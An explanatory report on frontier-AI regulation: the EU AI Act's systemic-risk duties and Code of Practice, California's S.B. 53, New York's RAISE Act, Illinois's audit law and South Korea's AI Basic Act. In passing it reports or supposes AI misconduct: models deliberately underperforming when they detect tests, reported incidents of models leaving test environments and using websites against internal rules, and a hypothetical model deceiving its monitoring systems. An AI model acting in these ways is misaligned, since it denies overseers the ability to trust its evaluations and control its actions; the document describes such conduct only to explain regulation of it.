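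## The European Union's duties on the most capable models, August 2025 to late 2026

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, the same year the American government dropped its reporting rules and its Diffusion Rule. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't.

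### Which models the Act covers

The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the basic duties for all of these models: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

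The stricter duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk of widespread harm, for example to health, public security or fundamental rights, that arises from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the model's size, its results on standard tests and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

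A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A company might show that a model trained inefficiently with 1.2 × 10^25 operations performs far below the frontier. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its status. A company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

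Open-weight models with systemic risk have the same safety duties as closed ones. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model usually becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an open model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. A small team that removes a model's safeguards would usually have none of these duties, so the original developer has to consider the danger of such changes before it publishes the weights.

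Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Four legal duties and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the Act gives developers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial (red-team) tests;
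- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay; and
- protect the model and the machines that hold it from attack.

The article does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much risk is too much. The Commission appointed independent experts to fill in the detail, and after nine months they published the safety chapter of a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Two shorter chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover the duties of all developers of general-purpose models.

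Signing the Code is voluntary. It gives companies a recognised way to show compliance with the Act and a clearer idea of what the Commission will check. The research centre CSET describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act. This overstates the benefit a little, because Article 55 gives that presumption to companies that follow European harmonised standards, and the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

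The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list in August 2025.

A company that doesn't sign the Code still has all four duties. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. In practice, Meta, which rejected the Code, has to explain how its measures differ from the Code's.

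### From training plan to safety framework

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, which are easiest to follow through a hypothetical model. Suppose a company approves and starts a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations on Monday 1 March 2027, using 20,000 H100s. At half their peak speed, the chips would pass 10^25 operations after about 12 days and finish in early June.

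The company knows on 1 March that the run will cross the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that notice is due this early because developers plan their training runs and allocate the computing power in advance.

The company must approve a safety framework within four weeks of notifying, by 12 April. The framework describes how the company will test its models, which levels of risk will trigger which safeguards, and when it expects a model to reach the next level. The company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approval. It must review the framework at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the framework isn't working.

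The framework must also name who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Code offers a safe way to fill them. A board committee oversees risk management, the executives who run research or products own the risks they create, an executive who runs neither monitors those risks, and an auditor or similar officer reports to the board on whether the risk management system is adequate. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

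The company then identifies the model's risks. It must always consider these four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks; and
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy, democratic processes or critical infrastructure. For each risk it identifies, it must write scenarios describing how that risk might lead to harm.

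### Testing and the decision to release

During training, the company runs quick, often automated tests at points it chooses in advance, such as each doubling of compute. It must complete a full assessment before release. Evaluators must get the best performance they can from the model, using tools and extra training if necessary, and at least match what a real attacker could do. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms because it has detected the test. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

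The company must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It then compares the model with the risk tiers in its framework. For the four named risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company must also include a safety margin for testing errors, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail.

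Suppose the company's framework puts a model in its "high" cyber tier if it can break into a simulated company network in 20% of attempts. Its own testers measure 14%, and outside evaluators with better tools reach 17%. The company's margin of five percentage points brings the figure to 22%, so it must treat the model as "high". Its framework then requires it to limit the strongest cyber functions to vetted customers and monitor their use. The company adds these safeguards and reassesses the model. If the remaining risk is acceptable by its own criteria, it can release the model. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict it.

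The Code contains none of these percentages. If the company had set the threshold at 30%, it could have released the same model with ordinary safeguards. The AI Office would have seen that threshold in the framework in April and could have questioned it months before the release. But the Code doesn't require the company to send the test results until the model goes on the market.

The timing matters even more for internal deployment. The Code covers risks from a company's own use of a model, but it requires the full assessment before market release, not before staff or automated agents start using the model. Until release, the company can rely on its quick tests unless they reveal a problem that calls for further assessment.

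It must also protect the weights, at a minimum against insiders and against outside criminals equivalent to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. This standard closely matches the third of RAND's five security levels, which is well short of the protection needed against the most capable states. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption compares models by capability, while the similar clause in the American Diffusion Rule compares them by the number of operations used to train them.

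### Outside evaluators and their exceptions

The company must test the model itself and also have independent evaluators test it for each systemic risk before release. The evaluators need adequate time, computing power and information, as well as access to a version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals might otherwise hide what the model could do if someone removed its safety training.

One of the two exceptions lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must expect no materially different route to harm, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight tests, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no other known reason to expect more risk. The reference can be a model that has been through the full process, or one released before the Code's publication, as long as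 nothing suggests its risks are unacceptable. A company can therefore sometimes rely on an older model that no outsider assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes the clause as broad and as one of the reasons the Code stays focused on the frontier.

The company can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it looks early and can't find qualified ones. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. One way to show that it looked is to hold a public call open for 20 business days. In the example, a company that waited until 7 June to open its call could not start a 20-day outside evaluation until 5 July, so it has good reason to begin looking while the model is still training.

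After release, the company must also give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### The Model Report and incident reports

Suppose the company releases the model on Wednesday 1 September. The company must have given the AI Office its Model Report by then. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It includes the test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It also describes how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. The company may redact the report only where national security law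 requires it.

If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can let the company send a shorter interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later. In this case the full report would be due by 22 September, three weeks after the public began using the model.

The Commission therefore does not approve a model before release. A company needs no equivalent of the Chinese filing number and can launch without a reply from the AI Office. Officials can object to what they read, but by the time the full report arrives the model may already have millions of users, or its weights may be on the internet.

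For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months. It also has to report serious incidents within these limits, which run from the day it learns that its model was involved:

| Harm in which the model was involved | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or their escape | 5 days |
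| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A company that learned on 4 October that its model had broken into another firm's network would have to report it by 9 October. It would then have to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The same deadlines apply when a company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm, so it can't wait until it finishes investigating to report. The Commission has published a standard form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

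### Criticism from industry and civil society

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code does go further on outside evaluation, because the Act's introduction treats outside testing as one option alongside internal testing, while the Code normally requires both. But the Code is voluntary, so Meta can still try to convince the Commission that internal tests are enough for a particular model. Kaplan's objection would be stronger if the Commission rejected every method that differed from the Code.

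More than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked that month for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, including those on general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would put European firms at a disadvantage. The Commission refused to pause these duties, but the Act already gave developers a year before enforcement, and the Code lets smaller companies write less detailed reports. Mistral signed the Code soon afterwards. Competitive harm is also harder to show when the rules apply equally to American and Chinese companies selling in Europe.

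Companies also complained about vague wording. The Code relies heavily on "appropriate" measures and "state-of-the-art" methods, and it defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a developer can't know in advance exactly what will comply. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) told companies not to expect fixed performance indicators in the final text. The defence is that fixed tests become outdated. China's standard, with its exact sample sizes and pass rates, is much easier to follow but contains no specific test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. Flexible wording is better for new dangers, provided the AI Office has enough expertise to challenge a weak assessment.

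Civil society groups worried more about how much the Code leaves to the developers, which set their own risk tiers and decide whether their models pass. Supporters reply that companies now have to justify those decisions to a regulator that can punish them, unlike under the Seoul commitments. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) gave this as one reason to expect the Code to move companies towards safer practices. The reply is only partly convincing, because the regulator can check whether a company followed its own criteria more easily than it can prove that the criteria were too lax.

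The exceptions to outside evaluation drew similar criticism. In the expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before deployment would effectively reduce the risk, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. That supports making outside evaluation the normal rule, though it does not show that every minor model needs one. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and repeating tests on weaker models could delay work on the strongest. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is harder to defend, because it lets the most dangerous kind of model go ahead without an outside check.

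Digital rights groups objected that discrimination, surveillance and other threats to fundamental rights were missing from the four mandatory risks. The Code tells companies to consider these threats when they look for other systemic risks, but a company that decides they are not systemic for its model doesn't have to analyse them further. The public may never see its reasoning, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

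### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give access, which can include the source code.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The article's title calls this a power to "request" measures, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers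 in those talks binding.

The Commission's general power under Article 93 of the AI Act to make developers comply covers Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and on representatives in the EU, but not Article 55, which includes the duty to assess risks. To force a company to improve a poor risk assessment, the Commission must therefore evaluate the model and find a serious concern, restrict the model, or use its separate power to fine breaches.

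Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose fines for breaking the duties, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a request to restrict or withdraw one.

Since nobody can recall copies of published weights, the Commission's strongest power is of little use against a dangerous open-weight model.

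### What the 2026 Omnibus delayed

The Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force in late July 2026, days before the Commission gained these powers. It mainly postponed duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and medical devices. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for most systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. New bans on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images apply from 2 December 2026.

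The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to the notification and designation rules in Article 52, and enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule. Companies had asked for a two-year pause. The Omnibus delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months and for those built into regulated products by 12 months.

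### First requests and later steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

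Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of general-purpose models must answer such requests under Article 91 of the Act and can be fined for false or incomplete replies. According to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer "simple" requests about some other AI systems.

The safety questions followed incidents in which models had left their test environments. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that in these incidents, OpenAI models used websites or communication channels against internal rules. The incidents included activity on RubyGems, a site for sharing software, before the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. A Commission spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure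 facilities to test such models itself and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

Arab48 reported that by October the Commission was reviewing the replies, and that the companies it had questioned included Chinese ones. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the EU had adequate tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. The requests were not findings of wrongdoing, and by early December the Commission had apparently not fined a model developer or withdrawn a model under the Act.

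On 27 November the AI Office invited proposals on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how much of a developer's internal models, training data, deployment logs and incident records the evaluators should see, and when the developer should be able to redact or delay their findings. An evaluator with that access could examine a model while the developer was still using it only in-house, months before the Code's full assessment is due. The AI Office will hold a workshop on the idea in January 2027. The call creates no new duty, but the Code already requires state-of-the-art evaluation. If experts come to accept embedded evaluation as the state of the art, the AI Office could expect it of signatories without a change in the law.

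## New laws in American states and South Korea, and proposals in Britain and Australia, from September 2025

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed S.B. 1047, California Governor Newsom signed S.B. 53, a narrower law on the same class of models. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. All three states require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, and only Illinois also requires an outside audit.

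### Who S.B. 53 covers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must have used that much computing itself, or intend to, so the law doesn't appear to cover a small team that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards.

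The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded start-up could train a covered model long before its sales reached $500 million. The start-up would have to publish only a basic report, which would include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses but nothing about the model's risks. It would also have to report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

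S.B. 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
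- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. It also seems to exclude cyberattacks in which a human closely supervises the model, such as a hacker directing it through an attack on a power grid. The EU's Code of Practice covers such attacks, as well as large-scale manipulation, which S.B. 53 leaves out.

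### The framework, the launch report and internal use

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased weights. The framework must also cover the risks of internal deployment, such as a model getting around the company's oversight.

The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how often a company should use outside assessors. But the company must follow the framework it writes, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. The company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If its model exceeds one of its own limits, the company could therefore raise the limit and release the model.

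A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. A company can include this in the "system card" that most large developers already publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

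California officials have no power to approve or delay the release, and they may first see the report on launch day. They learn more about models in internal use, because a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model months before its release, whereas the EU's Code requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market. But the company decides how thorough the assessments are, and the state sees only the summaries.

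### Incidents, fines and employees

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

S.B. 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. If hackers copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, a developer following the EU's Code would have five days to report the theft. Under S.B. 53 the developer would usually not have to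 report it, even though stolen weights may cause harm years later.

Fines can reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The ban on materially false or misleading statements may deter companies more, because a lawsuit over such a statement would embarrass a company in front of customers and investors. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

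The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. Employees' reports may be the state's best source of information, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has followed its own framework.

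### From S.B. 1047 to S.B. 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, and S.B. 53 follows their recommendations on transparency, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the final law omits the "kill switch" and third-party audits that were in earlier proposals.

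The largest change is that S.B. 53 drops the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer breaks the law if it misleads the public or ignores its own framework, but not just because its model is too dangerous. The maximum fine for a first violation also fell, from 10% of the model's computing cost to $1 million. However, California can now fine a company for a missing document even if no one has been hurt.

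The new law is broader than S.B. 1047 in some ways. It replaced the $100 million training-cost threshold with a revenue test, so models no longer fall out of scope as computing gets cheaper. It also requires regular summaries about internal use, which S.B. 1047 did not.

S.B. 53 does little about Newsom's objection that S.B. 1047 missed smaller, specialised models, because it has no lower threshold for biological models. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might eventually need another law. It told the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to change the threshold itself.

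### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It included yearly safety reviews and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

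The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replace the original text with text that mostly repeats S.B. 53, including its thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and the ten subjects of its framework. The amended law places no duties on companies that only use or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

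New York's Act is stricter than California's in several details. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened. Its framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. It needs the state's agreement to send its summaries on internal use less often than every three months. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. However, the Act has no whistleblower protections comparable to California's.

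New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can write rules, including ones that require companies to report or publish more. This power could matter more than the current differences between New York's law and California's, because officials could, for example, require companies to report stolen model weights without waiting for the legislature.

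Large developers must register with this office by filing a disclosure statement that names their owners and contacts. From 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. Developers must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A company that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day. Registration gives the state a list of companies to supervise but doesn't license their models.

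### New York's testing centre

On 10 November 2026 Hochul announced that the state would test models itself, at the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, part of the state university at Binghamton. Private donors gave $30 million and the state gave $25 million to start the center, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). More than 80 scientists will take part, using the state's Empire AI computing cluster.

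CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that the centre will examine whether people can manipulate AI systems or get dangerous results from them, and whether the systems compromise privacy. Greg Morrisett, one of the centre's leaders, also wants to study how to prevent AI agents from escaping their "sandboxes", the closed environments where developers test them.

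Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. The RAISE Act gives it no right to see unreleased models or versions without safeguards, so the centre can evaluate models before release only if their developers cooperate. Its researchers can still look for faults in released models and publish what they find without a company's permission, which would be useful to customers and to the new office.

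### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois restored the duty that California and New York had dropped. Its legislature passed S.B. 315 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to the software company Airia. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 7 July.

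The Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. Its other audit rules, summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, cover the auditor's access, how long companies must keep the results and what they must publish. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, starting with protections for whistleblowers and a disclosure to the state, and the duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin on 1 January 2028.

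Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader move from disclosure to verification. An audit should catch a company that promises to test for biological weapons and then skips the tests, but is much less likely to catch one that promises little. The EU's Code addresses a different problem by having outsiders test the model. A company whose framework doesn't promise outside testing could pass its Illinois audit without any outsider having tested its model.

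The auditors may also have a conflict of interest. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who is drafting a similar law, raised the problem of companies choosing and paying their own auditors during a December 2026 panel. At the same event, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said lawmakers must first define what an audit measures. Both concerns are valid, and Illinois has until 2028 to address them.

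Two California bills from 2025 deal with AI auditors. S.B. 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary, and in an early version it gave a developer a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. That would have encouraged developers to seek an audit, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. A.B. 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill required frontier developers to be audited. They would complement a law like Illinois's, which creates demand for auditors but depends on their quality.

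### One developer under three laws

Suppose a company had $600 million in revenue in 2026 and releases a model on 1 March 2027 that it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It is over both thresholds in all three states, so it is a large frontier developer in each. The table lists its main duties.

| Duty | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
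| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | Same, with more detail | From 1 January 2028 |
| Risk summary for a new model | Publish by release | Publish by release | Publish before release |
| Internal use | Summary to the state every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Framework must cover the risks |
| Registration | None | File by 1 January 2027 and renew every two years | Disclosure to the state from 1 January 2027 |
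| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, according to Airia |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Separate maximum for later violations |

If the company discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 April that its model has been deceiving its monitoring systems, and the case meets the legal definition, it must report this to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by 20 April. In practice it would probably send both reports by Thursday, since a document filed in one state is hard to keep from another.

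The thresholds make a large difference. If the company's revenue were $450 million, it would not need a safety framework or a risk summary in California or New York. If it had trained the model with 9 × 10^25 operations, these laws would not apply to that model, but the EU's duties would if the company sold it in Europe.

If the company also ignored its framework, missed an incident deadline and published a misleading statement, it could pay at most $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. The $10 million total is about 1.7% of its revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it would be 0.05%, far below the EU's limit of 3%.

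### Attempts to override state law

Since 2025, the technology industry and the Trump administration have tried to block state AI laws or replace them with a single national standard. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a theory that existing federal rules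 override some state AI laws.

None of these steps cancelled a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, as arguing that the president has no authority to cancel one. He is correct on the main point. An executive order can direct federal lawyers and attach conditions to some grants, but overriding a state law requires a federal statute, a valid regulation under one, or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

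The pressure may still have influenced Colorado, which rewrote its 2024 law on AI discrimination in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version dropped many of the old one's testing requirements. But Colorado had already postponed the old law, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the rewrite.

A bill in Congress is a more serious threat to the frontier laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first version in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and introduced the bill in the House on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the central subjects of S.B. 53, the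 RAISE Act and S.B. 315.

Schruers argues that different rules in each state are expensive, especially for small companies. His association estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster use of AI, so the estimate depends on its assumptions about growth. The argument is also weak for frontier safety laws, because they spare small companies. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three states' laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. Companies worth billions can manage the differences so far, which are mostly in deadlines, registration and the Illinois audit.

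Fiefia objects to a three-year ban because it would stop states from responding to new dangers. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he doubts that Congress will act soon. A single federal law would suit frontier models better than fifty state laws, since a dangerous model doesn't stay in one state. The main difficulty is that overriding state laws without imposing strong federal duties would leave a gap in regulation.

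On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed turning the bill into a "floor", which would override weaker state laws but let states keep more protective ones. For example, if Congress set a reporting deadline of 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline would no longer apply, but Illinois could still require audits even if Congress did not. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

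Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, which makes a broad override of state laws less likely. On 22 November, governors of both parties asked Congress to preserve the states' authority over how people use AI while leaving national and international risks to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The state laws stand for now, and at the December panel neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

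### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Unlike the American state laws, South Korea's AI Basic Act is national. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it deals with support for industry, labels on AI-generated content and "high-impact" uses such as medicine and hiring, but Article 32 covers the safety of very large models.

The government set the compute threshold by decree at 10^26 operations, the figure that California uses. Under the decree, a system must also meet conditions on how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights. Officials expected few models, if any, to qualify at first.

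A company with a qualifying system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act doesn't require an outside audit or approval before release. Submissions aren't automatically made public, whereas California's law requires companies to publish such information on a website.

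The penalties are small and indirect. The ministry can first order a company that neglects its Article 32 duties to correct the problem or stop. If the company disobeys, it can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adapt, so the first can't come before late January 2027. The order to stop is much stronger than the fine, but a foreign developer might be tempted to ignore it and pay the $20,000.

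The Act tries to deal with that by requiring larger foreign companies to appoint a representative in South Korea. The tests for size include total revenue of 1 trillion won, revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or a million daily users in the country. The developer with $600 million in revenue (roughly 870 billion won) would be below the first threshold, but far above the second if it earned most of its money from AI.

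### Japan's choice of voluntary measures

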